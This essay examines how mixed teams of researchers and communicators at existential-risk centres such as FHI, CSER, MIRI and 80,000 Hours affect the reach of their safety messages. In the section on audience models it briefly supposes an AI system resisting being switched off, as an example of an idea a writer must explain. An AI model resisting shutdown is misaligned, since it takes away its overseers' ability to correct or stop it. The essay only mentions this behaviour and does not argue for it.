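# Mixed teams of researchers and communicators in existential risk research, and how they affect the reach of safety communication

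## Existential risk centres and the people who communicate for them

Existential risk research is the study of threats that could end human life or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A number of research centres have taken up the subject since the early 2000s. Much of what they write is technical, so many of them also work with professional communicators. A mixed team includes both people trained in the research and people trained in writing, film, design, teaching or media work. It is hard to tell how much this mix of skills, rather than the topic, funding or luck, explains how many people a message reaches. A good part of the difficulty is that the centres differ so much from one another.

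Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. They treat it as an especially severe kind of global catastrophic risk, a wider class that includes anything that could do serious harm on a planetary scale. The survivors of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity could rebuild, but nobody could rebuild after an existential catastrophe.

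Most researchers accept nuclear winter, an engineered pandemic and destructive AI as core cases of existential risk, according to E-International Relations' *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* (2022). They disagree about what else to include, and some would add slow collapses in which no single event causes the damage.

The centres mainly produce papers and books, run workshops and conferences, and advise governments. More recently they have added courses, newsletters and video.

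### Kinds of centre

Some centres are part of universities. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. The institute describes its aim as shielding them from ordinary academic pressures so that they could work on very large questions. Its researchers still reached the public, mostly through books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). The New Republic's *Apocalypse Soon* reports that the auditorium was full at a Thursday lunchtime launch event for *Superintelligence* in London. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. By the institute's account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining contracts.

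The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. It is still operating, and has been part of the larger Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023. The centre's *About us* page lists more than thirty expert workshops among its achievements. S.M. Amadae, a specialist in nuclear security, became director in 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reports that in 2026 she and colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki published a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons for ordinary citizens, and that she recorded a video interview to go with it.

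Other centres are independent nonprofits, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which works only on AI. MIRI says its work is largely split between communications and technical governance research, which includes studying what a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development would have to contain. *Announcing* (2026), MIRI's update from June of that year, introduces a daily news channel and reports six new research papers for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference.

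The Future of Life Institute, which opened in Boston in 2014, has a broader remit. It divides its work into policy and research, communications, grantmaking and a programme on desirable futures. Its recent projects include a summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index and a one-day assembly in Washington.

A third kind of organisation mainly explains other people's research. In July 2025, the video programme at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, launched a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its first film retold *AI 2027*, another group's written scenario of how advanced AI might develop. According to *Open position* (2026), a job advert 80,000 Hours published in May, the film had over ten million views and the full-time video team had four people. 80,000 Hours also runs a headhunting service, which De Santis reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (August 2026)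 had run 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter.

### What the jobs are

The centres' job adverts and staff pages give a better idea of people's daily work than the words "technical" and "creative", which describe skills only loosely.

- Researchers do the underlying analysis. They work out how a catastrophe could come about or what might prevent it, and write this up for other specialists.
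- Technical writers and research editors make specialists' drafts readable. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, took on a senior research editor in January 2026. *MIRI Comms is hiring* sketches an imaginary team meeting at which a staff writer has spent the week cutting a governance document to 66% of its length.
- Press officers deal with journalists. In *Senior Communications Manager*, an advert from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the duties include keeping a press list, pitching for coverage and drafting press releases, fact sheets and talking points.
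- Scriptwriters decide in what order a viewer meets the facts. 80,000 Hours' *Open Contracting Position on the Video Team* gives a sample of the criticism a good one can offer: a passage drags because it sets out how something works before viewers have been given any reason to want to know.
- Presenters speak to the camera. Aric Floyd, who hosts AI in Context, has a background as an actor.
- Film editors assemble the footage. Phoebe Brooks, a filmmaker, leads on this for the same channel and on production generally.
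- Web designers build and maintain the sites where most readers find the work. Future of Life Institute's *Taylor Jones* describes one, a graphic design graduate who looks after all of the institute's websites.

Larger organisations may have most of these roles in-house. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists an editor, a podcast host and a design manager in one department and policy researchers in another.

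People in this field often have both research and communication skills. Bostrom wrote both the research and the book that brought it to a general audience. Amadae, an expert on nuclear security, writes for citizens and appears on video. Some communicators also do research. Besides presenting, Floyd does research, writing and outreach, and 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026) for an assistant to him lists fact-checking among the tasks. 80,000 Hours also wanted a contract writer for his scripts, who did not have to be an expert in AI safety but did have to "engage seriously with technical and philosophical arguments".

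Job titles are therefore a poor guide to whether a team is mixed. A centre might employ nobody whose main job is to explain its work to outsiders and still have a director who is a gifted explainer. It can also be unclear who belongs to the team. The adverts describe one of the four full-time members of the 80,000 Hours video team as an actor and another as a filmmaker, and mention no research training for the other two. But the team also works with outside advisers and the people it films. If they count as members, the team is plainly mixed; otherwise, it looks more like a group of well-read communicators.

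### Reach, understanding, belief and action

Reach is how many people a message gets to and for how long. It is the easiest result to count and the one centres most often publish. Understanding is whether those people could state the claim correctly, with its conditions and uncertainty. Their belief has changed if they now find the claim more or less likely than before. Action is whatever they do afterwards, such as changing jobs or writing to a politician.

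Air travel shows how a message can reach people without their understanding it, believing it or acting on it. People see airlines as dangerous compared with cars "when they're really not", James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*. Suppose two million people read a newspaper article explaining this. Some will think it is about one particular airline. A nervous passenger may understand the argument but still suspect that the statistics leave something out. Another reader believes the article but drives six hundred miles anyway because she is afraid of flying. Somebody who never saw the article flies because the ticket was cheap. The newspaper would therefore learn very little about what its readers believe by counting passengers.

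The same gaps appear in existential risk work. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reports that the *AI 2027* film had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time at the time of writing, or between nine and ten minutes a view. But a commenter on the post objected that the film left out important caveats about the scenario. If the objection is fair, even someone who watched the whole film could come away with a firmer prediction than the evidence supports. In *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, a post announcing the second film, the video team itself wrote that many people know about AI but aren't sure how to start thinking about it.

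MIRI's June 2026 update touches on reach, belief and action. A clip from a Harvard talk by MIRI's Nate Soares went viral on TikTok, which shows reach. A survey before and after the talk measured people's views on existential risk from AI, and MIRI reports that the talk "made waves" without giving the size of the change. The update also urges readers to contact their political representatives, which would count as action. Because the survey covered people who had come to a book talk at Harvard, while the clip reached whoever was scrolling on TikTok, a change in the Harvard audience's views is almost no evidence of how the clip affected its viewers.

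Chana and Aric, in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, said that the channel would "inform, entertain, and energize". A film could entertain viewers very well but fail to inform or energize them.

### Does the mix of skills cause the reach?

A mixed team's effect on reach is the number of people a piece of its work reached minus the number it would have reached if researchers alone, or communicators alone, had produced it with the same finding and budget in the same week of news. Nobody can observe the second number, so it is tempting to compare one centre with another instead.

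Comparing the reach of centres with and without communicators can easily mislead, because the centres may also differ in funding and subject. For example, one centre might have three film-makers, an income of $5 million and a subject that is often front-page news, while another has no communications staff, a tenth of the income and a paper on ecosystem collapse. If the first reaches a hundred times as many people, its film-makers may account for nearly all of the difference or hardly any of it.

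Real centres differ in these ways, including in how they are funded. MIRI set out in December 2025 to raise $6 million and received $1.8 million from small donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds. According to *University of Cambridge*, the Future of Life Institute's record of a $1 million grant, the institute's support made it possible for the Cambridge centre to recruit a director in 2023. Because the institute has funded the centre and both are in this comparison, their results are not independent.

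Reach also depends on the topic, because some dangers are much easier to turn into a story than others. Kareiva and Carranza, two of the contributors whom Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduce, observe that the cause of catastrophe in disaster films is often corporate greed or a flawed society, and that in no big Hollywood film has it been ignorance of how ecosystems behave. A centre working on that ignorance therefore starts at a disadvantage in reaching the public, which no scriptwriter can fully remove.

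Organisations also differ in how large an audience they want. The Oxford institute tried to protect its researchers from distraction. MIRI now wants to get its views "in front of as many eyes as possible", and Future of Life Institute's *Communications Associate* (2026) describes a national public engagement campaign with plans to expand. An organisation that wants a mass audience will hire communicators, but it will also spend more on promotion, choose more popular subjects and accept more interviews.

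Wider reach can also lead organisations to hire more communicators. After the success of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI announced that it hoped to hire between two and eight people for communications. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of interest* invited editors, scriptwriters and producers to apply once the first film had passed three million views. Because of this kind of hiring, the number of communications staff would correlate with audience size even if the new recruits added nothing, so the correlation can't prove that they increase reach. The recruits may still help, and both organisations already had communicators working on the original successes.

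Luck is harder to measure, but the two films in the 80,000 Hours retrospective give a rough idea of how much factors other than staffing matter. The same small team, with much the same mix of skills, made both within a few months, yet one had 8.9 million views and the other 2.7 million. The first had been out three months longer, but viewing of both had largely tailed off by then, so the extra time probably explains only part of the gap. Subject, timing and YouTube's recommendation system presumably explain some of the rest. The comparison cannot show how a team without that mix of skills would have done.

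It is unclear whose team should get the credit when the researchers and film-makers work for different organisations. Rational Animations, an outside studio, made a video inspired by a chapter of the MIRI book. *The AI Doc*, a cinema documentary, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, and MIRI's only part in making it was interviews with two staff members. A study that counted only each centre's own employees would miss these collaborations.

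A controlled test would give one finding to several teams with equal budgets, randomly choose which teams were mixed, and release the results under similar conditions. That would be expensive, and a centre with an urgent message has little reason to hold back half its talent. Some centres are also wary of being judged this way. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member called it a trap to focus "only on clearly legible short chains" from cause to result, since some worthwhile projects have a small chance of success and no easy way to demonstrate it. That is reasonable for a group trying many unusual things at once, but it also means that the centres' own records were mostly not designed to separate the effect of a mixed team from other influences.

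## Deciding who does the communicating

A centre that has something to explain to the public must decide who will explain it. The researchers can do it themselves. The centre can hire a communication specialist to work in the research group, or give the job to a separate department or production team. It can also fund or advise outside creators, such as YouTubers, documentary makers and museum curators. Many centres use more than one of these approaches at once.

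Research institutes in other fields differ in who does their communicating. In *Public communication by research institutes compared across countries and sciences*, Entradas, Bauer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,030 institutes in eight countries, in subjects from agriculture to the humanities. They found that 38% had their own communications staff, typically two or three full-time posts. About half relied on the central press office of their university or parent organisation, and a small minority had no specialist help.

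The table compares the four arrangements. Its entries are rough judgements based on the cases discussed below, and one very good or very bad hire could make any of them wrong.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Accuracy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers speak for themselves | No extra salary, but less time for research | Fast if the right researcher is free and willing | Strong on the research itself; outsiders may not follow the explanation | Mostly with the individual researcher |
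| Specialist inside the research group | One salary, similar to a junior researcher's | Moderate, because one person can only do so much | Good if the specialist takes part in research discussions | Shared between the specialist and the researchers |
| Separate department or production team | Several salaries, plus production costs | Fast for routine news, slower when researchers must approve a draft | Depends on how closely the team works with researchers | Mostly with the centre's managers |
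| Outside creators | From a few hours of advice to a full production budget | Depends on the creator's schedule | Depends on the creator's care and willingness to take advice | Weak, unless a contract says otherwise |

### Researchers who speak for themselves

The Future of Humanity Institute relied heavily on its own researchers to communicate its work. Sandberg (2024), one of its first researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it never had trouble getting the public interested, unlike many parts of Oxford's humanities division. His colleagues wrote for magazines such as *New Scientist*, and in 2006 they started the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, from which the online forum LessWrong later grew. At least eight of them were invited to present their work to the UK parliament. Sandberg was a regular guest in the British media whenever cryonics or extraterrestrial intelligence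 came up.

Researchers who do their own communicating can answer questions they haven't prepared for. Toby Ord and two colleagues used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. If a radio presenter asked Ord why he worried more about human inventions than about volcanoes, he could explain how the team calculated the limit and how far he trusted it. A press officer would have to stick to the briefing or promise to call back.

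Researchers can also start projects quickly, but they may need outside staff to expand them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some of the institute's researchers set up a forecasting project that reached 10,000 users a day, according to Sandberg. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to extend its forecasts to the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. The expansion never happened because the university would have found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because the project needed to hire outside software engineers.

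Having researchers do the communicating takes time away from research, and the expense is easy to overlook because the centre hires nobody new. If a researcher earns £42,000 a year and spends one day a week on interviews, the centre pays about £8,400 a year for those interviews, and none of it will appear in a communications budget.

The institute tried to protect its researchers from distraction. Sandberg writes that it often worried about getting too much media attention, because this took time and could lead to a cascade of misunderstandings. But some researchers enjoyed outreach and found that it let them look at their work from unexpected angles.

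A centre that relies on its researchers to communicate its work also needs to be free to hire people who explain things well. The institute lacked that freedom. Sandberg reports that belonging to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines, and that the rules shut out anyone without a conventional academic background. A good science journalist with no PhD would presumably have had little chance of being hired.

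The institute had money to hire. In 2018 it received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, its most important funder, but much of this went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later froze hiring altogether. Although the rules limited hiring from other disciplines, Ough reports that the institute employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

Most of what is known about this dispute comes from the institute's side, since the university answered Ough's detailed questions with a general statement. But some former staff also blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg admits that it made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take them. So researchers who could interest the public in existential risk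 weren't always good at explaining themselves to the administrators who processed their grants. Sandberg advises finding friendly "translators" who understand both sides.

The record of the institute's operations staff supports letting people work across roles. Sandberg writes that most of the really successful ones joined in research discussions and helped to write papers. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's administrator, co-wrote a report on technological risks with its researchers and became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Working across roles would also help with communication. For example, an events organiser who understands the research can describe a lecture accurately without taking up the lecturer's time. But Sandberg is a researcher judging his colleagues, and researchers may well think more highly of people who like talking about research.

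### A specialist inside the research group

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge chose to make communication part of its research. In 2019 it advertised a research post in "outreach and communication for a science of global risk". The post was open to professional communicators who could work in a research setting and to academics who knew about communication. The person hired would design outreach strategies, review what others had learned about science communication, study how CSER's scenario exercises worked and write papers on this work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the project, and the post was initially funded until November 2022.

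Lara Mani got the job and started in January 2020. She had a degree in geological hazards, had worked as a geotechnical engineer, and had designed a video game for her PhD to teach people on the Caribbean island of St Vincent about volcanoes. In a 2020 interview for CSER's *Meet the Researcher*, she said that people who work on disaster risk often use creative methods with very little evidence that they help, and she wanted to find out which ones do.

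One method Mani planned to test at CSER was *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI. She wanted to know how well it drew people into conversations about AI safety and whether it affected their decisions. A busy press officer would rarely have time to investigate this. Players might enjoy the game and praise it on a feedback form, then make the same decisions they would have made anyway. Without a follow-up, CSER could easily mistake their enthusiasm for evidence that the game had influenced them. According to Lucy Cavendish College, Mani's work has also included scenario exercises on possible futures in biosecurity.

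The results of the appointment are easier to see in research than in public reach. Her CSER staff page, *Lara Mani*, lists a 2023 paper evaluating how the Seismic Research Centre at the University of the West Indies kept people informed during the 2020–21 eruption of La Soufrière on St Vincent. Her work with that centre made her runner-up for a Cambridge award for research impact and engagement. She also co-founded the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, a non-profit that promotes monitoring and preparation for very large eruptions. She has since become an assistant research professor, according to the University of Cambridge page *Dr Lara Mani*.

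Five of the seven publications selected for her CSER page are about volcanoes, and only the La Soufrière paper evaluates a communications campaign. Universities reward publications, so a specialist in a research post may gradually do more research and less communicating. This may suit CSER, which studies volcanic risk anyway and has gained a researcher in the subject. But a centre that hired someone mainly to increase its audience might be disappointed.

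Mani's main audience may not be the general public, either. *Existential Risk with Lord Martin Rees* (Templeton World Charity Foundation, 2023), a summary of a podcast in which she took part, reports her view that the first step is to build awareness, especially among governments and policymakers. In their review of the field, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Sundaram and Mani thank people at the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council for their support with the draft. Such a review could succeed if a few dozen officials read it closely, and CSER's social media following would be a poor measure of its success.

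Clare Arnstein, the centre co-ordinator, oversees CSER's communications from day to day, rather than Mani. Arnstein also handles recruitment, grant spending and events, according to CSER's profile of her, and is deputy manager of CSER's parent institute. Many of CSER's researchers communicate too. In the months around Mani's arrival, Martin Rees talked to the physicist Brian Cox on the BBC, and Simon Beard went to a meeting meant to help scientists and climate activists communicate science better. A later CSER report on six cases of working with policymakers lists communication among the skills researchers need, along with project management and specialist knowledge.

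In early 2020, CSER reported 12,202 website visitors in two months, more than 7,000 newsletter subscribers and 8,542 Twitter followers. Mani had only just started, so these figures are at best a baseline for judging what happened after she arrived. The website had about 200 visitors a day, compared with 10,000 daily users for the Oxford forecasting project. People badly wanted forecasts during the pandemic and would probably have looked for them whoever had made them, so the gap shouldn't be attributed to staffing.

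CSER has continued to create posts that combine research with engagement. In April 2026 it advertised for someone to work on a national project to help civil servants find and use academic research. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) describes a job that combines research with designing workshops and training, and lists a salary of £31,236 to £35,608 for a research assistant and up to £46,049 for a research associate.

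Communications staff in the same parent institute don't seem to cost more than the research assistant. University of Cambridge's *Communications and Events Administrator (Fixed Term)* (2026), a job advert from one of CSER's sister centres, offers exactly the same salary range. But the post is initially funded for only one year. Someone new to the subject could spend several months learning what the researchers claim, and then have to start looking for another job.

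### A separate department or production team

Some centres give communication to people who do little else, as MIRI does with its communications department and 80,000 Hours with its video team. Such a team can publish every week even when the researchers are busy, and can include a film editor or designer whom no research group would hire on its own. It also gives journalists someone to contact. A small centre, however, may not be able to afford the several salaries required.

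The staff also have to decide which findings to promote. According to earlier studies described by Entradas and colleagues, central press offices at universities and large research organisations tend to work for the institution's reputation. Research with surprises, big numbers, conflict or catastrophes is more likely to get their attention than research that would do more to enlighten the public.

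CSER's publications from the months around Mani's arrival show how this could go wrong for an existential risk centre. One was a mathematical model of the decline of the Western Roman Empire. Another reviewed the methods people use to estimate the probability of existential catastrophes, and concluded that researchers in the field often repeat badly made estimates when better ones exist. A press officer could pitch the Roman Empire paper to a newspaper in one sentence. The review would be much harder to pitch, though more useful to somebody who had just read an alarming number in the news.

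The Cambridge centres have tried an arrangement between a separate department and a specialist in each group. The University of Cambridge (2024) advertised for a communications coordinator at another of CSER's sister centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at a salary of £33,966 to £44,263. The coordinator would manage that centre's events, websites and newsletters and advise the rest of the parent institute. Sharing a coordinator can save money, but each centre gets less of that person's time. If three centres split a £39,000 salary equally, each would pay £13,000 for a third of the coordinator's time, and if all three published something important in the same week, two would have to wait.

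Moving people between organisations can keep a communications department in touch with research. CSER took on Georgiana Gilgallon as a visiting researcher while she was director of communications at the Future of Life Institute, to work with Mani on the evidence for different ways of communicating risk. She had enough research training to do this, having studied philosophy at Cambridge and spent a summer as a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute.

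### Outside creators

An outside creator may already have an audience that a research centre would need years to build. The YouTube channels Rational Animations and Kurzgesagt turned several Future of Humanity Institute papers into animated films. One of the films, *How to Take Over the Universe (in Three Easy Steps)*, explains a scenario by Sandberg and his colleague Stuart Armstrong, and shows both of them as cartoon characters. The YouTuber CGP Grey animated Bostrom's *Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, which first appeared in a medical ethics journal. Bostrom had already written it as a story, so it was presumably much easier to animate than an ordinary paper.

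Advising requires little from a centre. Sandberg gave ideas to *Year Million*, a National Geographic television series, and to an exhibition about the future at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London. By giving some of his time, he could bring the institute's ideas to viewers and visitors who would never have opened one of its papers. But an adviser can't make a producer accept his corrections.

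Sometimes creators use an idea with little involvement from the researchers. Sandberg credits Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation with inspiring Hervé Le Tellier's *The Anomaly*, which won the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, and became an international bestseller. Few research centres could commission a book like that. But readers can enjoy the novel without understanding how Bostrom's argument works, and he had no obvious way to make sure they understood it.

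Paying a creator can give a centre more control. A contract might specify the subject, set a delivery date and let researchers check the script. However, viewers may trust a YouTuber partly because she chooses her own subjects. If they learn that an organisation worried about AI paid her to make a film about its dangers, some will take the film less seriously. The centre could avoid this by giving her a grant with no conditions, but then it couldn't stop her from publishing something misleading. It would also be hard to know what the money had achieved if she had already been planning to make the film.

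### Do communications staff make institutes more active?

We can't tell from the individual centres what would have happened if they had chosen differently, but the survey by Entradas and colleagues at least allows a comparison across many institutes. They approached 8,033, mostly in 2017 and 2018, and about a quarter responded. The director or another member of staff usually filled in one questionnaire for the whole institute, estimating how often it had used 28 kinds of communication in the past year. These fell into three groups: public events such as open days and school talks, traditional media such as interviews and press releases, and new media such as blogs and YouTube.

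The median institute reported 21 public events, 25 media interactions and 52 online interactions in a year. Most of the online activity was on institutes' own websites, and 46% of institutes never used Facebook. A small group of institutes did much more than the rest. The average institute spent around 3% of its annual research budget on public communication, excluding communications staff's salaries.

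Entradas and colleagues then tested which features of an institute were associated with more communication activity, controlling for its country, field, size and research budget. Having communications staff predicted more online activity (standardised coefficient 0.16). A higher share of researchers taking part in public communication predicted more public events (0.22) and more traditional media work (0.21).

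A standardised coefficient measures every variable in standard deviations, which express how far institutes typically are from the average. If two institutes are alike except that one is a standard deviation higher on researchers' involvement, the coefficient of 0.22 means that this institute's predicted score on public events is about 0.22 standard deviations higher. A coefficient of zero would mean that involvement made no difference to the prediction.

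In this analysis, an institute either has staff or doesn't. Since 38% have them, going from "no" to "yes" is a change of about two standard deviations, so the coefficient of 0.16 implies a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in online activity. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an institute from the middle to ahead of about 63% of the others. That difference is noticeable, but many institutes without staff would still be more active than many with them.

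Country, field, size and research budget explained about 13% of the variation between institutes. Staff, communications funding, researchers' involvement and having a communications policy explained another 13% or 14%, leaving nearly three quarters unexplained.

An institute's field had a limited effect on how it communicated. Medical institutes held fewer events than agricultural ones, for example, but use of new media did not differ between fields. Topic may still affect how many people pay attention.

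The survey did not measure audiences, so a podcast counted the same however many people listened to it. The scores behind the coefficients also only partly captured how much communication an institute did. For new media, they reflected only whether an institute used each channel, so an institute that posted on Twitter every day got the same credit as one that posted a few times a year. For events and traditional media, every frequency above once a year counted the same. The researchers also dropped policy events, newsletters and websites from the scores because these fitted the statistical model poorly, although they are some of the main ways a centre like CSER reaches people.

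Entradas and colleagues acknowledge that it is also impossible to tell whether the staff or the activity came first. They nevertheless suggest that staff alone will not make an institute more active, but that an institute without any is unlikely to become highly active. This may be right, but a survey taken at one point in time can't establish it. That would require records from the same institutes before and after they hired staff.

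The results also can't show whether a specialist should work inside the research group or in a central department. When Entradas and colleagues compared institutes with and without staff, they grouped those that relied on a central press office with those that had no help. The 38% figure is also somewhat doubtful, because institutes that cared about communication may have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The list of online channels left out TikTok, so the online results may be out of date.

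A centre that can afford only one new post can still use this pattern to decide how to spend the money. If it wants to give more school talks and interviews, a communications officer will probably not achieve much unless the researchers agree to take part, so it may do better to free some of their time. If it wants to be active on YouTube, it will probably need to pay somebody, because online activity was more closely linked to staff and funding than to researchers' involvement.

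## Getting researchers and communicators to work together

A centre that hires a writer still has to get her and the researchers to agree on a text. MIRI found this hard in 2024, when it turned from technical research to persuading governments and the public. Its staff have written about the attempt in unusual detail, including the parts that went badly. But they are describing their own work, and the fullest account is by one of the new writers.

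### A research institute starts hiring writers

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI changed course because it had become more pessimistic that anybody would solve the problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* states that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on, and that communication was meant to support the policy goal.

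A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* said that MIRI had probably recruited its staff for their technical knowledge, while outreach might need quite different skills.

MIRI dealt with this mostly by hiring. According to Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, its communications team had two members at the start of 2024. Rob Bensinger had largely done the work by himself since 2014, and Gretta Duleba, the manager, had been full time only since September 2023. The team hired Harlan Stewart as a generalist in February and two writers, Joe Rogero and Howe himself, in late April. Howe writes in MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* that he had been a high school English teacher for nineteen years.

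Duleba described the search in the communications strategy she wrote for MIRI that May. She wanted excellent communicators who could keep to valid arguments and who shared MIRI's outlook, but people with all three qualities were much harder to find than people with one or two. She hoped MIRI could later relax the requirement about outlook, because it seemed easier to explain the danger of AI to a good writer than to explain great writing to somebody who already agreed with MIRI.

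Howe had donated to MIRI's predecessor and volunteered for it before his first teaching job. The team therefore agreed from the start that advanced AI was likely to be catastrophic and that governments should halt it. But its members disagreed about the people they were writing for.

### Two ideas of the reader

An audience model is a communicator's set of working assumptions about what an audience knows, doubts and will find persuasive. Howe was surprised by how much these models varied inside MIRI. The senior staff had spent years arguing with intelligent, well-read people, and knew the many mistakes such people make in following MIRI's arguments. The new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, who might struggle to follow a technical argument at all. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

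A page can be held up when a researcher and a communicator have different readers in mind, though both may be right about the readers they have met. Suppose a former teacher has 400 words to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off. A senior researcher reads the draft and adds three paragraphs to answer an objection he has heard in dozens of conversations, that a machine has no survival instinct. The former teacher knows from the classroom that most people will stop reading somewhere in the second of those paragraphs, so he replaces all three with a story. The researcher finds that the story allows the misunderstanding he was trying to prevent, and the draft has to be revised again.

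MIRI also had several audiences, which made it easier for colleagues to misunderstand each other. Duleba's strategy put policymakers and their staff first, then the advisers they rely on, especially those with national security experience, and then the general public. She also wanted to keep talking to very technical people, partly because they would hold MIRI to a high standard. A congressional aide and a machine learning engineer will get stuck at different places on the same page, so two colleagues who disagree about "the reader" might just be thinking of different people.

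MIRI's rules for its own writing, which Howe lists in *Communications in Hard Mode*, left less room for compromise. Writers must sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants, label guesses as guesses, and remove weak arguments, even persuasive ones. If MIRI believes that only an international halt will be enough, they must ask for a halt, not for a smaller measure that they privately regard as a first step. They must also avoid crowd-pleasing language and any phrase that might make readers think about party politics.

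Howe found this harder than he expected. As a teacher he had been used to being the most careful thinker in the room, but at MIRI he wasn't. He also wanted people to enjoy what he wrote, and the team worried that lively prose could backfire. Readers used to marketing might assume that an engaging piece was meant to sell them something, and discount it.

Another point still debated, according to *Communications in Hard Mode*, was whether and how to use authentic human connection. Intellectual readers tend to suspect that anyone with strong feelings is biased. Howe accepted that the science should be dispassionate, but suspected that a group trying to provoke a worldwide response would need to report its findings with some human warmth.

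### Trying to settle the argument

By spring 2024, Duleba had concluded that these clashing audience models were a major obstacle to finishing work. The team tried several remedies over the rest of the year.

Communications staff and senior leaders held strategy sessions, many of them at a retreat in August. Howe says the retreat helped to reconcile some of the differences, and that the participants rated it a great success. Their rating shows that they got on well, which is useful in a new team, but people who get on well can still disagree about the details of a draft.

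The new writers also got feedback from experienced colleagues, including Bensinger, MIRI's president Nate Soares and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Such feedback is a good way to pass on knowledge of the arguments and of how specialists misread them. It is less suited to sharing what a new writer knows about an audience, such as a teacher's knowledge of bored sixteen-year-olds, unless the mentor is also willing to learn from the writer.

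Other questions needed evidence from outside. Duleba wrote down MIRI's views on how its argument fits together and how people respond to it. She then had long conversations with people who had thought about AI to very different degrees, and checked the views against what they said. Some of her colleagues began similar conversations with people they knew. Rogero tried rapid message-testing services, which show members of the public alternative wordings and collect their reactions.

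In an hour-long conversation with Duleba, a person can explain where he stopped following, but he is only one person, and he is being polite to someone who cares a great deal about the subject. A rapid test can compare two wordings across hundreds of people, but it doesn't show why one did better. Howe reports "some success" with the conversations and gives no figures for either method. He writes that by the end of the year the work had produced new hypotheses that still needed testing.

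Testing a draft on outsiders gives a team evidence about what will confuse readers. Without it, a co-founder who disagrees with a junior writer will usually win, whether or not he is right. If eight of ten visitors to the draft page get stuck on the same sentence, his seniority no longer matters much.

### A slow year

MIRI's main project for the year was a new website, which missed its planned launch dates. Howe mentions difficulties with web developers and changes of strategy partway through, but he says the biggest challenge was the writing. The team made many false starts trying to be both approachable and precise. It quietly launched the site in early 2025, with a plain-language explanation of the AI problem and a shorter briefing.

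The explanation later appeared on LessWrong as *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025). *The Problem* lists six authors, including Bensinger and Duleba from the communications side and Soares and Yudkowsky from the senior staff. Its estimated reading time on LessWrong is 32 minutes, which is long for a page meant to bring newcomers up to speed. It may be this long because each author insisted on answering the objection they hear most often.

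Some of the team were disappointed by how little they published in 2024. One of them, answering a question from Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that much of the apparent quiet came from the work of changing direction, and that the team was putting more effort into long projects it had not yet announced. MIRI could afford to wait, since its reserves would last about two years according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*. A centre that depended on annual grants might have had to close the project before the website was ready.

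The writers had a clearer success with their own colleagues. In the second half of 2024, MIRI's technical governance team began asking them for help finishing papers. Howe says this went well, and the two teams then started working together earlier. This was easier than the website because the governance researchers had already decided what a paper claimed and which specialists it was for, so the writers could concentrate on making it clear. A writer who joins earlier can also point out that a paper has two main arguments, or none, before anyone has spent a month on it.

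Howe wrote that in 2025 the team planned instead to err on the side of promptly saying what needed to be said, even if its members were still a little dissatisfied with the wording.

### The book

Duleba's 2024 strategy had already proposed "a short, powerful book for general audiences" and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out. This was a sensible response to the quarrel over audience models, because the senior staff could use the reference to answer every objection they had met, and readers who had never thought of those objections wouldn't have to read the replies.

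Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. It reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. These ranks are relative to other books that week and don't show how many copies it sold. One commenter on that post noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and wondered what the ranking meant.

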